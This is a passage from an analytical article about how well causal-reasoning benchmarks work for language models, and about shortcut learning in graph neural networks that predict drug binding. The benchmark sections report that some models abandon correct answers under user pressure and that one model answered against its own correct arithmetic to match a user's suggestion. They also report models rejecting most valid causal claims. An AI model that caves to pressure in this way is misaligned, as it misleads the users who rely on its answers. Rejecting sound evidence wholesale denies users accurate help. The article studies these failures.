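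The association question only checks that the model can read the numbers. Co-occurrence gives the wrong answer to the counterfactual question because it treats the man as a typical user of the acid drug, and four in five of those users take aspirin. The question changes only whether he takes the acid drug, so he still goes without aspirin and still has his heart attack.

A model that rejected every causal claim would answer the intervention question correctly, and its answer would look careful. The question set can detect such a model only if it also includes valid causal claims, such as the claim that giving everyone aspirin would reduce heart attacks (the rate would fall from 10% to 5%).

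The information in the prompt also affects what a question tests. If the prompt states that the acid drug has no effect, the model only has to apply that fact consistently; otherwise, it has to identify the doctors' prescribing habits as a possible explanation for the difference. Formal question sets test whether a model can apply stated causal facts, while sets of everyday stories mostly test whether it can identify other explanations.

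### Questions with computed answers

*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (Jin, 2024) describes two of the best-known formal question sets, CLadder and Corr2Cause. CLadder has 10,000 questions. For each one, the designers start with a causal graph and a formal query, compute the answer, and then translate the question into everyday language. Corr2Cause has more than 200,000 questions, which test whether a model can identify which causal conclusions follow from a list of correlations.

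A question in the style of Corr2Cause could use the 1,000 patients. Aspirin, the acid drug and heart attacks all correlate with one another, but among patients with the same aspirin use, the acid drug and heart attacks are independent. If there are no hidden causes, it follows that the acid drug has no direct effect on heart attacks. Aspirin may not have one either, because the same pattern would appear if heart attacks led people to take aspirin and doctors then added the acid drug.

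The 17 language models that Jin and co-workers tested on Corr2Cause did little better than guessing. Fine-tuning helped on questions similar to the training examples, but the models still failed on questions that differed from them.

Newer models do much better on at least one formal set. CounterBench (Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains counterfactual questions about stated causal structures at several levels of difficulty. *CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues) cites it as evidence that the best models performed near chance on such questions. But Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested six leading models on CounterBench in *The Illusion of What If*, and the scores ranged from 77% for Qwen3-Max to 86% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with GPT-5.5 at 84%. The prompts may have differed, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gain.

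Strong models still fail on harder formal questions. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had GPT-5 write structural causal models as short computer programs with up to ten variables. The variables had either meaningless four-letter names or medical ones. Running a program gives the correct answer to any intervention or counterfactual question about it. The tested model had to predict every variable in the program, so a lucky guess was far less likely than on a yes-or-no question.

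| Model | Nonsense names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| The same model after training on such questions | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

To train the small model, Astorga and colleagues let it attempt questions about programs with nonsense names, kept the solutions that gave the correct answer, and fine-tuned it on those. They started with programs of two variables and worked up to eight. The resulting model came close to GPT-5.5 on nonsense names and improved on medical names it had never trained on. Training on code helped with medical questions in ordinary prose more than training on prose did, and training on code followed by prose worked best.

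So a low score on a formal set can mean only that a model has had little practice at this kind of calculation. It is weak evidence that language models are incapable of causal reasoning, since a few rounds of fine-tuning more than doubled a small model's score. A high score is equally weak evidence that a model can find causes. The Causal Hierarchy Theorem doesn't rule out a high score, because the prompt contains the whole causal model and the language model only has to work out its consequences. A language model could answer every question correctly and still fail to suspect aspirin when reading patient records.

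Astorga and colleagues also mark counterfactual questions leniently, accepting any outcome consistent with the observed facts. There is often more than one such outcome, because several values of the background factors fit those facts, as with the woman who took aspirin and stayed well. A model can therefore get full marks for stating one possibility as if it were certain, which would be a serious fault in a medical opinion.

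### Valid claims and traps

Real questions seldom come with a causal graph. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,147 short cases, most of which pair a story with a causal claim that the model has to accept or reject. The valid claims rest on designs such as randomised trials and natural experiments, and the invalid ones contain one of ten traps, including confounding, survivorship bias and the post hoc fallacy. In one invalid case, golfers who use a certain brand of ball have better scores, but they also have more experience and better training. A good answer rejects the claim and names the missing evidence, since "more research is needed" earns no credit. Here, that evidence could be a comparison of equally skilled players who received their balls at random.

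Geng and colleagues score the two kinds of error separately. The first two columns of figures below come from 100 cases, half of them valid. The other two come from 304 cases in which the model answered and then faced disagreement.

| Model | Valid claims accepted | Invalid claims rejected | Correct at first | Correct after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90% | 100% | 87.8% | 84.5% |
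| GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 100% | 98.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 100% | 61.8% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 100% | 96.7% | 27.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 40% | 96% | 81.6% | 20.7% |

Claude Haiku 3.5 did well on the traps, but it also rejected most of the valid claims. A doctor who relied on it would ignore good trials along with bad correlations. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) reviews studies in which GPT models made the opposite error and reported causes where there were none. One possible reason is that writers often mark a causal relation with words such as "therefore" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated. In another study in the review, Qwen models instead answered that there was too little information, even when the text contained enough.

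GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, got a perfect score on these 100 cases, which suggests that they were easy. This may be partly because of how the set was made. Language models wrote many of the cases, and a case went to human review only if two models agreed on its answer. Requiring agreement removes mistakes, but also cases that would have confused models of that generation.

In a larger test, Geng and colleagues used 1,360 cases in which the claim was tempting but wrong. GPT-3.5 accepted the claim in 17.3% of them, GPT-5.2 in 3.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 1.5%. The lower rates are not clear evidence of progress, because a model that rejected every claim would have had a perfect score. Separate scoring was supposed to prevent this problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also helped to check the examples used to generate the larger set.

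### Pressure from the user

The last two columns of the table are more worrying. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got almost everything right at first, then abandoned three quarters of its correct answers when challenged. GPT-3.5 improved, but this doesn't require better understanding, because with only two possible answers, switching from a wrong answer always gives the right one.

In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) compared causal questions with school arithmetic. Five models from 2025 or earlier abandoned correct answers in 30.1% of causal cases and 2.1% of arithmetic ones. However, the misleading hint in arithmetic came with the problem, whereas the pressure in causal cases came after the first answer. A difference between the subjects is still plausible, because a model can check a sum by redoing it but has no such procedure for deciding whether confounding explains a difference between patients.

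Even in arithmetic, models sometimes work out the right answer and then give a different one. Llama 3.3 correctly added 20 and 25 to get 45, then answered 50 to match the user's suggestion. Chang and Geng had a second model check whether the conclusion followed from the working, without giving it the correct answer. On arithmetic, this corrected many of these errors for every model. On 1,000 causal cases, a version of the check that named the suspected trap and made the model draw a causal graph raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 by 9.7 points and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 8.0, but slightly lowered GPT-4o's. In 51 cases, nothing helped any model, and the reasoning was consistent throughout but led to a wrong conclusion.

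Geng and colleagues make a related claim, that models often name the flaw in an argument but still accept its conclusion. They report that five models detected the trap in 77% to 91% of cases but failed to act on it in about half of all cases. However, Chang and Geng print the same percentages but define them as the share of *detected* errors that remained after the second model's criticism. The two definitions cannot both be right, and the numbers can support the claim about half of all cases under only one of them.

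For counterfactual questions, CausalT5k has a third answer besides valid and invalid, for cases that the facts don't settle. One such case is whether the Portland basketball team would have won six championships if it had drafted Michael Jordan, who won six with Chicago. Nobody can say, because the team-mates, coaches and injuries would have been different. On 200 counterfactual cases, GPT-4 Turbo got 71.5% right. GPT-5.2 got only 59.5% right, partly because it called too many settled cases unsettled. Claude Haiku 3.5 got 31% right, no better than guessing, and in 34% of cases it invented causal mechanisms that were not in the story.

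### Writing tasks

The word "cause" in a question cues a model to be careful. *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?* (Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues, 2024) tested models without that cue. Three models wrote a newspaper headline for each of 100 research abstracts about absurd correlations, taken from a website that collects them. Three of the researchers classified the headlines by hand. GPT-4o mini presented the correlation as causal in 35% of cases and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 34%. One such headline was "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power". Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so least often, at a rate close to the 22% an earlier study found in human-written press releases.

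In a second version, the user wrongly assumed that the abstract reported a cause. All three models then wrote more causal headlines, and GPT-4o mini had the largest rise, 17% according to Carro and colleagues. The models are now old, and some of the headlines may have been jokes, since a link between a meme and wind power is absurd, so the study is a poor guide to how often models exaggerate ordinary medical findings. It does show that a model can write causal claims without being asked a causal question, which an exam on causal inference would not detect.

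CoBe, from Raghavan and colleagues, is also a writing task, but it uses 2026 models and is much more closely linked to counterfactuals. A model reads a short story and rewrites it as if one thing had been different. The designers illustrate the intended meaning with an old example from philosophy. If Oswald *did not* shoot Kennedy, somebody else did, because Kennedy is dead. But if Oswald *had not* shot Kennedy, and he was acting alone, Kennedy would have lived. We reach the first conclusion by keeping the death and looking for circumstances that usually go with it, and the second by keeping the circumstances and working out what would have changed.

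In one of the 2,377 stories, a professor notices that the sky is always clear when he listens to classical music on the way to the observatory. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. The model has to rewrite the story so that he listened to music that night. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's version, the sky was clear and the view was brilliant, as if the music had caused the weather.

The same error appears in a medical story. A surgeon sees a fractured femur on a scan and schedules an operation, and the model has to rewrite the case as if he had recommended physiotherapy. The fracture should remain, since the surgeon's decision cannot affect a scan he has already seen. In the designers' version, the staff are baffled and report him to the hospital's medical board. Claude Opus 4.7 instead changed the fracture to soft-tissue inflammation, which made physiotherapy the sensible treatment.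 It replaced the patient with one who would typically receive physiotherapy, just as the co-occurrence answer in the acid-drug example replaces the man with a typical user.

A rewrite passes only if it meets every criterion for its story. GPT-5.4 Pro passed 55.7% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 53.7% and Claude Opus 4.7 52.4%. Gemma-27B, a much smaller open model, reached 48.5%. The most common error was changing something that the altered event could not have affected.

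The models may simply have understood the request differently. Someone who asks for a case rewritten with physiotherapy might want a believable case, and a surgeon who recommends exercises for a broken femur is hardly believable. Raghavan and colleagues worded each request in three ways and found almost no difference in the scores, which is some evidence against this explanation. But all three wordings ask for a rewritten text. A plain question, such as whether the bone would still have been broken, would help to distinguish a misunderstanding of the task from a mistake about causes. From the two examples, I suspect the models would do much better on it.

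### Open questions scored step by step

Many counterfactual questions have no single correct answer, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench from 220 such questions, taken from public websites including the alternative-history forum AlternateHistory and the *xkcd What If* site. The set has 113 questions about science and technology, 79 about history and society, and 28 about both.

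Since there is no answer key, GPT-5.4 marks the explanation. It first breaks the answer into separate claims and draws an arrow wherever the answer presents one claim as leading to another. It then checks each arrow against the text and gives it 1 if the answer explicitly supports the link and 0 if not. The process metric is the average over the set E of causal arrows:

$$PM = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in E} s(e)$$

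The rubric metric uses a list of n criteria written for the question, such as whether the answer sticks to the premise and covers the main mechanisms. GPT-5.4 gives each criterion a score $S_j$ from 1 to 10:

$$RM = \frac{1}{10n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} S_j$$

The final score is the average of the two, expressed as a percentage.

| Model | Process | Rubric | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.94 | 63.31 | 64.62 |
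| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.39 | 54.82 | 59.11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.43 | 52.24 | 56.33 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.78 | 54.50 | 55.12 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.07 | 46.45 | 52.26 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.07 | 49.92 | 51.99 |

The top two models now have successors. Wang and colleagues also classified the faults in answers that scored below 60, and an answer can have more than one.

| Fault | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
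|---|---|---|
| A causal step is missing or unsupported | 49.3% | 60.6% |
| The chain of consequences breaks up | 42.0% | 41.3% |
| The answer gives too little detail on mechanisms | 18.8% | 34.9% |
| The answer misses the question's own criteria | 15.9% | 27.5% |
| The answer departs from the premise | 14.5% | 30.3% |

Of the five faults, departing from the premise is the closest to following co-occurrence, because the model reverts to patterns from its training text. It was the rarest fault for GPT-5.5. The most common fault, a missing step, may be a fault in how the answer is explained, since an expert who skipped an obvious step would also lose marks.

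A more basic limit of the process metric is that it measures whether an answer states a link, not whether the link is true. An answer that clearly explained how withdrawing the acid drug would cause more heart attacks could get full marks on it. The rubric is meant to catch such errors, but it depends on the judge's knowledge. Some marks are also lost through the judge's own errors, since people who checked the extracted arrows found between 8% and 11% of them invalid.

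WhatIfBench may largely measure a model's general ability. Its ranking of the six models correlates at 0.94 with a general index of model ability, compared with 0.37 for CounterBench. Six models are too few to be sure, but a thorough, well-organised writer would do well on both metrics without being especially good at causal reasoning.

### Judges and leaked answers

A language model used as a judge may favour models from its own family. GPT-5.4 ranked GPT-5.5 first, so Wang and colleagues repeated the marking with Claude Sonnet 5. The ranking stayed the same, and the final scores changed by 0.63 points on average. In CoBe, Claude Opus 4.7 marked every model's answers, including its own, and ranked itself last among the three leading models. Favouritism therefore does not explain the main results of either question set.

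A weak judge is a bigger problem. Chang and Geng had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 mark the same responses to causal questions. By GPT-4o's marks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abandoned 17.1% of its correct answers under criticism but had a net gain of 30 correct answers. By GPT-5.2's marks, it abandoned 33.3% and had a net loss of 11. Whether criticism appeared to help the model therefore depended on which judge marked the answers. Formal sets avoid this problem because a program supplies the correct answer.

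Contamination, where a model has already seen the questions or answers in training, affects the sets differently. The websites behind WhatIfBench publish discussions along with the questions, so a model may have read a good answer to the question it is asked. Raghavan and colleagues keep 1,370 of their 2,377 stories private, which offers some protection. But they also recommend CoBe for training models, and a model trained on such stories may learn what graders want without making fewer causal mistakes elsewhere. The gains from fine-tuning in *CauSim* show how much practice on one type of question can raise a score.

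Few of these questions come from medicine. Only 6.6% of the stories in CoBe concern health, and Zhao and colleagues find that most sets of this kind draw on news, Wikipedia and general knowledge instead of clinical records. They add that models can use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions, and that models which do well on short, simple texts do much worse when a long text describes several causes of different strength. Patient records are usually like these longer texts, and they are also hard to turn into counterfactual questions because nobody knows what would have happened to a real patient under another treatment. The designers have to invent the patient or assume a causal model, and the accuracy of the answer key then depends on that assumption.

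## Removing inputs: what graph networks learn from the connections alone

Anyone with a model's training data can delete or scramble part of the input, retrain the model and check whether its score drops. Much of the data on drugs and proteins is public, so several groups have done this. If a model predicts how strongly a drug binds to a protein just as well without any information about the protein, its score is no evidence that it learned how binding works.

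Graph models may well mistake co-occurrence for cause. An edge in a biomedical graph usually exists because somebody tested two things together, prescribed them together or mentioned them in the same article. Protein interaction networks mix direct physical contacts with indirect associations between members of the same protein complex, as Mesinovic and colleagues note. A missing edge can mean either that two things don't interact or that nobody has checked.

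The number of links per entity also varies widely. BioKG is a knowledge graph, a graph of entities joined by labelled relations such as "drug treats disease". *Knowledge Graph Embeddings in the Biomedical Domain* (2023) reports that its entities have 39 links on average, with a median of 5 and a maximum of 2,872. Some of this variation is biological, since some proteins bind many molecules. But researchers also tend to return to proteins they already know how to study, and every new study adds links. In both cases, an entity with many recorded links is a good guess when predicting a new link.

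### Guessing from link counts

Suppose chemists developed six drugs against proteins 1 and 2, then tested the drugs on proteins 3 and 4 to check for side effects. The results are invented.

| Drug | Protein 1 | Protein 2 | Protein 3 | Protein 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | binds | binds | no |
| B | binds | no | no | binds |
| C | binds | binds | no | no |
| D | binds | binds | no | no |
| E | binds | binds | no | no |
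| F | binds | binds | no | no |

A simple rule can predict a hidden result without any chemistry by going with the majority of the other five results for the same protein. If we hide each of the 24 results in turn, the rule predicts 20 of them correctly, or 83%. It fails only on the four exceptions in the first two rows, where the chemistry of the particular drug matters.

Now we add a fifth protein that nobody has tested with any drug. Each drug binds to two of the four known proteins, so the counts give every drug the same chance of binding to the new one, and the rule does no better than random guessing. A random test split would not reveal this weakness, because it holds out individual results and leaves the other results for the same protein in the training data.

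The rule is also unreliable for protein 1. It would predict that any new compound binds to protein 1, but most compounds picked at random would not. The high count partly reflects what the chemists chose to test.

### Scrambled molecules

A published model turned out to behave much like this rule. DeepPurpose predicts whether a small molecule, or ligand, binds to a protein from the ligand's chemical structure and the protein's amino acid sequence. It is not itself a GNN, but its training data form a graph, with ligands on one side and proteins on the other. Chatterjee, Walters and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the generalizability of protein-ligand binding predictions with AI-Bind*, examined a version trained on 10,416 ligands and 1,391 proteins from the public database BindingDB. For each ligand or protein i, they calculated the share of recorded results that were positive:

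$$\rho_i = \frac{k_i^+}{k_i^+ + k_i^-}$$

where $k_i^+$ is the number of recorded binding results and $k_i^-$ the number of non-binding ones. Protein 1 in the invented table has a share of 5/6. In BindingDB, 92% of the ligands had only positive or only negative results, and DeepPurpose's predictions for a protein correlated at 0.94 with the protein's share.

Chatterjee and colleagues then built a model for comparison that uses only the numbers of positive and negative links. They scored each model by the chance that it ranks a random binding pair above a random non-binding pair, so guessing scores 0.5.

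| Test pairs | DeepPurpose | Link counts only |
|---|---|---|
| Ligand and protein both in the training data | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| New protein, known ligand | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Ligand and protein both new | 0.61 | 0.50 |

In the invented table, the rule failed for a new protein because every drug had the same record. Most ligands in BindingDB have one-sided records, so link counts still work for a new protein if the ligand is familiar. They fail only when both the protein and the ligand are new. *AI-Bind* (2021), the preprint of this work, reports that link counts also predict very well in simulated networks where a few nodes have most of the links.

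In the final test, Chatterjee and colleagues shuffled the structures, so that each ligand and protein kept its own binding results but had another's structure. DeepPurpose's overall score fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. The structures had apparently served as identifiers that linked each molecule to its binding results.

Chatterjee and colleagues conclude that DeepPurpose "disregards node features", which slightly overstates what the shuffling test shows. The test shows that a model can reach this score without any real chemistry, so the score is not evidence that the model learned chemistry. But a model trained on the true structures could still have learned some. The drop to 0.61 on new pairs is better evidence that it learned little that is useful beyond familiar pairs. MolTrans, which uses a more elaborate representation of molecules, fell further, from 0.95 on familiar pairs to 0.57 on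 new ones.

The remedy, AI-Bind, changes the training data so that every ligand and protein has both positive and negative examples. There are too few measured negatives for this, so it adds more by picking pairs that are far apart in the network of known binding. A ligand is one step away from the proteins it binds to, and three steps away from the other proteins that those proteins' ligands bind to. AI-Bind assumes that pairs seven steps apart don't bind, because binding in BindingDB gets weaker on average with distance. It also learns its descriptions of molecules beforehand, from 19.9 million compounds and 546,790 proteins without binding results. On new pairs it scored 0.75, compared with 0.65 for DeepPurpose trained on the same balanced data.

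That is a real improvement on a hard test, but the test included pairs at least eleven steps apart as negatives, so part of the gain may come from telling near pairs from distant ones. Chatterjee and colleagues also checked predictions for proteins involved in COVID-19 with docking, a computer simulation of how well a ligand fits a protein. Of AI-Bind's 84 top predictions, 74 passed their binding threshold of −1.75 kcal/mol, where lower means stronger binding. But the median for the 44 bottom predictions was −3.0, so at least half of the pairs that AI-Bind rated least likely to bind also passed.

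### Predicting binding strength without the protein

Graph networks often have the harder task of predicting how strongly a ligand binds to a protein from the three-dimensional structure of the two together. Most train on PDBbind, a collection of such structures with measured binding strengths. In *Predicting or Pretending*, Yang, Shen and Huang (2020) trained a convolutional network on this collection and found that it predicted binding strength about as well from the ligands alone as from the full structures.

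A model can predict binding strength well without the protein in at least two ways. Larger molecules tend to bind more strongly, so size alone is informative. Chemists also make many variants of a promising molecule for the same protein, so a similar ligand in the training data indicates roughly how strongly a new one will bind. Researchers call this second method ligand memorisation.

In *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*, Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2023) examined which edges influenced the predictions of six GNNs. They estimated how much each edge contributed to a trained model's prediction, instead of removing the protein and retraining. Their method, EdgeSHAPer, adds an edge to many random selections of the other edges and averages the change in the prediction. They then counted how many of the 25 most influential edges lay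 within the ligand, within the protein or between the two.

In five of the six GNNs, 60% to 70% of these edges lay within the ligand and only 21% to 28% connected the ligand to the protein. The sixth, GC-GNN, relied on both kinds about equally, and its share of connecting edges rose from 34% for weakly binding ligands to 52% for strongly binding ones. In a University of Bonn press release, *Artificial intelligence* (Seiler, 2023), Bajorath explained that the models mostly "remembered" chemically similar molecules.

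This evidence is weaker than it first appears, because a second method, GNNExplainer, gave quite different shares for some models. For the simplest GNN and strongly binding ligands, 53% of the edges that GNNExplainer identified as influential connected the ligand to the protein, compared with 22% for EdgeSHAPer. GC-GNN also wasn't especially accurate despite its greater use of connecting edges, since three of the other five GNNs had smaller average errors.

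*Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* reports contrary evidence. It applied four attribution methods to GNNs on two other data sets and found that the most influential ligand atoms tended to touch the protein. But the part of a drug that touches the protein is often shared by a whole family of drugs, so a model that only recognised the family could rely on the same atoms.

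### Removing near-duplicates

If models memorise, removing the examples they could have memorised should lower their test scores. *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction* (Graber, Stockinger and colleagues, 2025) compared PDBbind with CASF2016, the standard test set of 285 structures. For 49% of the test structures in the CASF benchmarks, PDBbind contained at least one near-duplicate, meaning a structure with a similar protein, a similar ligand in a similar position, and a similar binding strength.

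They removed these near-duplicates from the training data, along with any training example that had nearly the same ligand as a test structure and a similar strength. They also thinned out groups of near-duplicates within the training data. In all, this removed about 12% of the examples. The errors below are on a logarithmic scale, where an error of 1 means the prediction is off by a factor of ten.

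| Predictor | Error, original training data | Error, cleaned training data |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar structures | 1.52 | 1.65 |
| Average of the five most similar ligands | 1.54 | 1.71 |
| Pafnucy, a convolutional network | 1.05 | 1.48 |
| GEMS, a new GNN | 1.22 | 1.31 |
| GEMS trained without the protein | 1.42 | 1.57 |

The methods in the first two rows only look up similar examples, with no learning, yet on the original data they did about as well as some published neural networks. Pafnucy had the smallest error Graber and colleagues could find for the full test set, and cleaning the data removed most of its lead over the look-up methods.

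However, the cleaned column probably overstates how much near-duplicates raised the old scores. The filter removed a near-duplicate only if its binding strength was within a factor of ten of the test structure's. Graber and colleagues kept the others because a model can learn from cases where a small change in the molecule has a large effect. But prediction by similarity goes wrong in those cases, so the near-duplicates left after cleaning were the ones that would mislead it.

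A more convincing comparison uses 144 test structures that had no such near-duplicate even before the cleaning. GEMS had an error of 1.48 on them when trained on the original data and 1.37 when trained on the smaller, cleaned data, which suggests that the repetition had led it to memorise.

GEMS does worse without the protein (last row of the table), and Graber and colleagues infer from this that it has a "genuine understanding" of how ligands and proteins interact. But the version without the protein still has a smaller error than either look-up, so the ligand alone predicts a good deal even after cleaning. The protein can also improve predictions without the model learning how the two interact, if the model identifies a familiar type of protein and predicts how strongly ligands usually bind to it.

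The same caution applies to the original data, where training without the protein gave an error of 1.42. A model can therefore get a respectable score without the mechanism. But the full model's error was 1.22, so it did get something from the protein. Testing whether it learned the fit between the protein and the ligand would require keeping both molecules and changing only the fit. *The Impact of Data on Structure-Based Binding Affinity Predictions* describes training methods that apply this idea by adding examples with the ligand in a wrong position. Methods that mask part of a graph during training have a similar aim.

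Near-duplicates are a problem in other benchmarks too. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) reports severe leaks in a popular dataset for drug screening, and *Revealing data leakage in protein interaction benchmarks* reports them for pairs of proteins, even where the designers had split the data by sequence similarity. In *Leak Proof PDBBind*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) produced another cleaned version of PDBbind and a new test set of structures deposited since 2020. Wei, Lu and colleagues still warned in *HonestAffinity* (June 2026) about models evaluated only on the usual leaky splits. Cleaning also depends on what counts as similar. *Generalization Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) tests GEMS again on stricter splits, which limit how similar the binding pockets of training and test proteins can be.

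### Link counts in knowledge graphs

Models for knowledge graphs usually give each entity a list of numbers, called an embedding, and score a possible edge by combining the embeddings of the two entities it would connect. Several studies covered in *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) found that these models do better when the right answer is an entity with many links. In one, Sadeghi and colleagues (2021) trained five such models on Hetionet, a biomedical knowledge graph, and found the same bias.

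*Pseudo-Riemannian Embedding Models for Multi-Relational Graph Representations* (2022) describes a model in which the effect of link counts is easy to separate. The model scores an edge by adding a term for each of the two entities, a term for the type of relation, and a term for how well the two entities match. On Hetionet, the number of links correlated at 0.69 with the entity terms' contribution to the predicted probability and at −0.05 with the match term's contribution. A user who wants new drug targets rather than well-known ones can therefore give the entity terms less weight. The remaining score still reflects association, because the match term also comes from recorded links.

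Published averages tend to hide this bias because they count every test link equally, and well-linked entities have most of the links. *BioBLP* (2023) therefore compared models at different numbers of links per disease. A model with an excellent average can perform poorly on rare diseases, which often have few links and the greatest need for new drugs.

### Why link prediction is a question of association

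An edge such as "aspirin prevents heart attacks" may state a causal fact from a randomised trial. But a model trained to predict missing edges learns which edges the graph is likely to contain, given the others. It learns associations, even when the edges are labelled "treats" or "causes". In a graph built from the records of the 1,000 invented patients, the acid-reducing drug would share many of aspirin's links, because the same patients take both. Its embedding would resemble aspirin's, and the model could easily give a high score to "acid-reducing drug prevents heart attacks".

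A decision about treatment needs a different quantity:

$$P(\text{edge between } i \text{ and } j \mid \text{other edges}) \quad \text{is not} \quad P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{treat disease } j \text{ with drug } i))$$

In a Stanford lecture, *Link Prediction and Causality*, Ribeiro (2023) illustrates the difference with the property company Zillow, which in 2021 offered to buy some homes at prices its model had estimated. Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by $304 million in one quarter, saying it had paid more for them than it expected to get back. Ribeiro's best guess at the reason is that the model had learned from homes already on the market. Owners who are ready to sell often improve their homes in ways the data don't record, so a similar home whose owner had no plans to sell may be worth less.

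Drug research has the same problem. Researchers choose what to test based on earlier successes, so the pairs they have tested differ from the pairs they haven't. Adding dates to the graph does not solve this. Ribeiro points out that a model can predict who will catch COVID-19 next from past infections without representing how the virus spreads, and such a model can't predict what would happen if people changed their contacts.

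Ribeiro and three co-workers worked out conditions under which one can answer the intervention question from a graph. Their method treats two pairs of nodes as interchangeable if they occupy the same position in the graph, so the outcome of an intervention on one pair is evidence about the other. This requires four assumptions: that nothing relevant changes between the intervention and its outcome, that the order in which the edges arose doesn't matter, that the names of the nodes don't matter, and that it doesn't matter whether a missing edge stands for a failure or for a pair nobody has tried. The last assumption is hard to accept in medicine. A drug that failed in ten trials and a drug nobody has tested both lack a "treats" edge, but doctors wouldn't consider them equally promising.

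## Planted shortcuts: methods that separate the causal part of a graph from the rest

Retraining a model without the protein can show that the model doesn't need it, but can't show which part of a molecule the model should use, because nobody knows that for certain. Researchers therefore also test models on artificial graphs. They decide which part of each graph determines its label, plant a shortcut next to it, and check whether a method can ignore the shortcut.

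### Houses on trees

Spurious-Motif is a widely used test of this kind. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) built a version with 18,000 graphs for *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*. Each graph has a small motif (a cycle, house or crane) attached to a larger base (a tree, ladder or wheel). The model has to name the motif, so the motif is the causal subgraph and the base is the shortcut subgraph.

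In the training data, each motif has a partner among the bases. Write C for the motif and S for the base, and number them so that partners have the same number. A graph's base then follows the rule

$$P(S) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } S = C \\ (1-b)/2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

At b = 0.9, 90% of the houses in the training graphs are attached to trees, 5% to ladders and 5% to wheels. A model that recognises only the bases gets 90% of the training graphs right. In the test graphs, motifs and bases combine at random, so the same model gets a third right, no better than guessing. At b = 1/3, they combine at random in the training graphs too, so there is no shortcut.

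Two details of the set-up affect the scores. The test graphs average 89 nodes and the training graphs 25, so a model has to handle a change in size as well as the shortcut. Wu and colleagues also decided when to stop training by checking each model on 3,000 graphs without the shortcut. People with a real problem would rarely have such graphs, and if they did, they could train on them.

### Invariance as a training objective

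The risk among users of the acid drug differed between the two invented hospitals, but the risk with aspirin was the same in both, as was the risk without it. If the records include the hospital, training can penalise a model for relying on relations that change from one hospital to another.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) does this by looking for a representation of the data for which the same final classifier is best in every environment. V-REx penalises differences in the model's average error between environments. Both need to know which environment each example came from. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* that this information is often missing for graphs, because assigning them to meaningful environments takes expert knowledge.

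Many published comparisons therefore give IRM random groups instead of real environments. In Wu and colleagues' experiment on Spurious-Motif at b = 0.9, IRM scored 35.1%, against 33.6% for standard training. A small gain is expected because the shortcut is equally strong in every random group, which leaves IRM no changing relation to detect. Low IRM scores in these comparisons are therefore not evidence against invariance as an objective.

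The methods below are meant to work without environment labels. Each relies instead on an assumption about how the causal subgraph differs from the shortcut subgraph.

### DIR: exchanging the bases

Wu and colleagues' own method, DIR, creates artificial environments by exchanging parts of graphs. A first GNN produces a list of numbers for every node, and the product of two nodes' lists determines how important the edge between them is. The most important edges form the causal subgraph, and the rest form the shortcut subgraph. The causal share is fixed, at a quarter of the edges for Spurious-Motif. DIR combines the causal subgraph of one graph with the shortcut subgraphs of others, keeping the first graph's label. If the division is correct, a house that was attached to a tree now also appears with ladders and wheels, still labeled "house".

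Let $R_s$ be the model's average loss when the shortcut subgraph s takes the place of the original one. DIR minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_s[R_s] + \lambda\, \mathrm{Var}_s[R_s]$$

The first term is the mean loss over all the inserted subgraphs, and the second penalises variation in loss between them. If the average loss is 0.2 with trees, 0.4 with ladders and 0.6 with wheels, the mean is 0.4 and the variance is about 0.027. A model with a loss of 0.4 for all three has the same mean but no variance, so its DIR objective is lower.

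During training, a second classifier predicts the label from the shortcut subgraph alone, and DIR multiplies its output into the main prediction. If a house is attached to a tree, the second classifier predicts "house" from the tree, which lowers the loss, so the main classifier learns little from this graph. It learns more from a house on a wheel, because the second classifier predicts another label from the wheel and raises the loss. After training, DIR drops the second classifier and predicts from the causal subgraph only.

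DIR assumes that exactly one part of the graph determines the label, and that the rest adds no information about the label once this part is known. Wu and colleagues describe a case that breaks this assumption, in which each graph contains several copies of the motif that determines its label. Copies of the house motif usually form a ring, while copies of other motifs form a line. The ring is a shortcut, but it is made of houses, so dividing the graph into two parts cannot separate the shortcut from the cause.

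At b = 0.9, DIR scored 39.9%, compared with 33.6% for standard training. Exchanging subgraphs without the variance penalty gave 37.1%, so the exchange accounts for more than half of the gain. But 39.9% is still poor for a task with only three labels, where the motif fully determines the correct one. DIR also identified the causal subgraph badly. On average, only one of the five edges it rated most important belonged to the motif, although the methods Wu and colleagues compared it with did worse.

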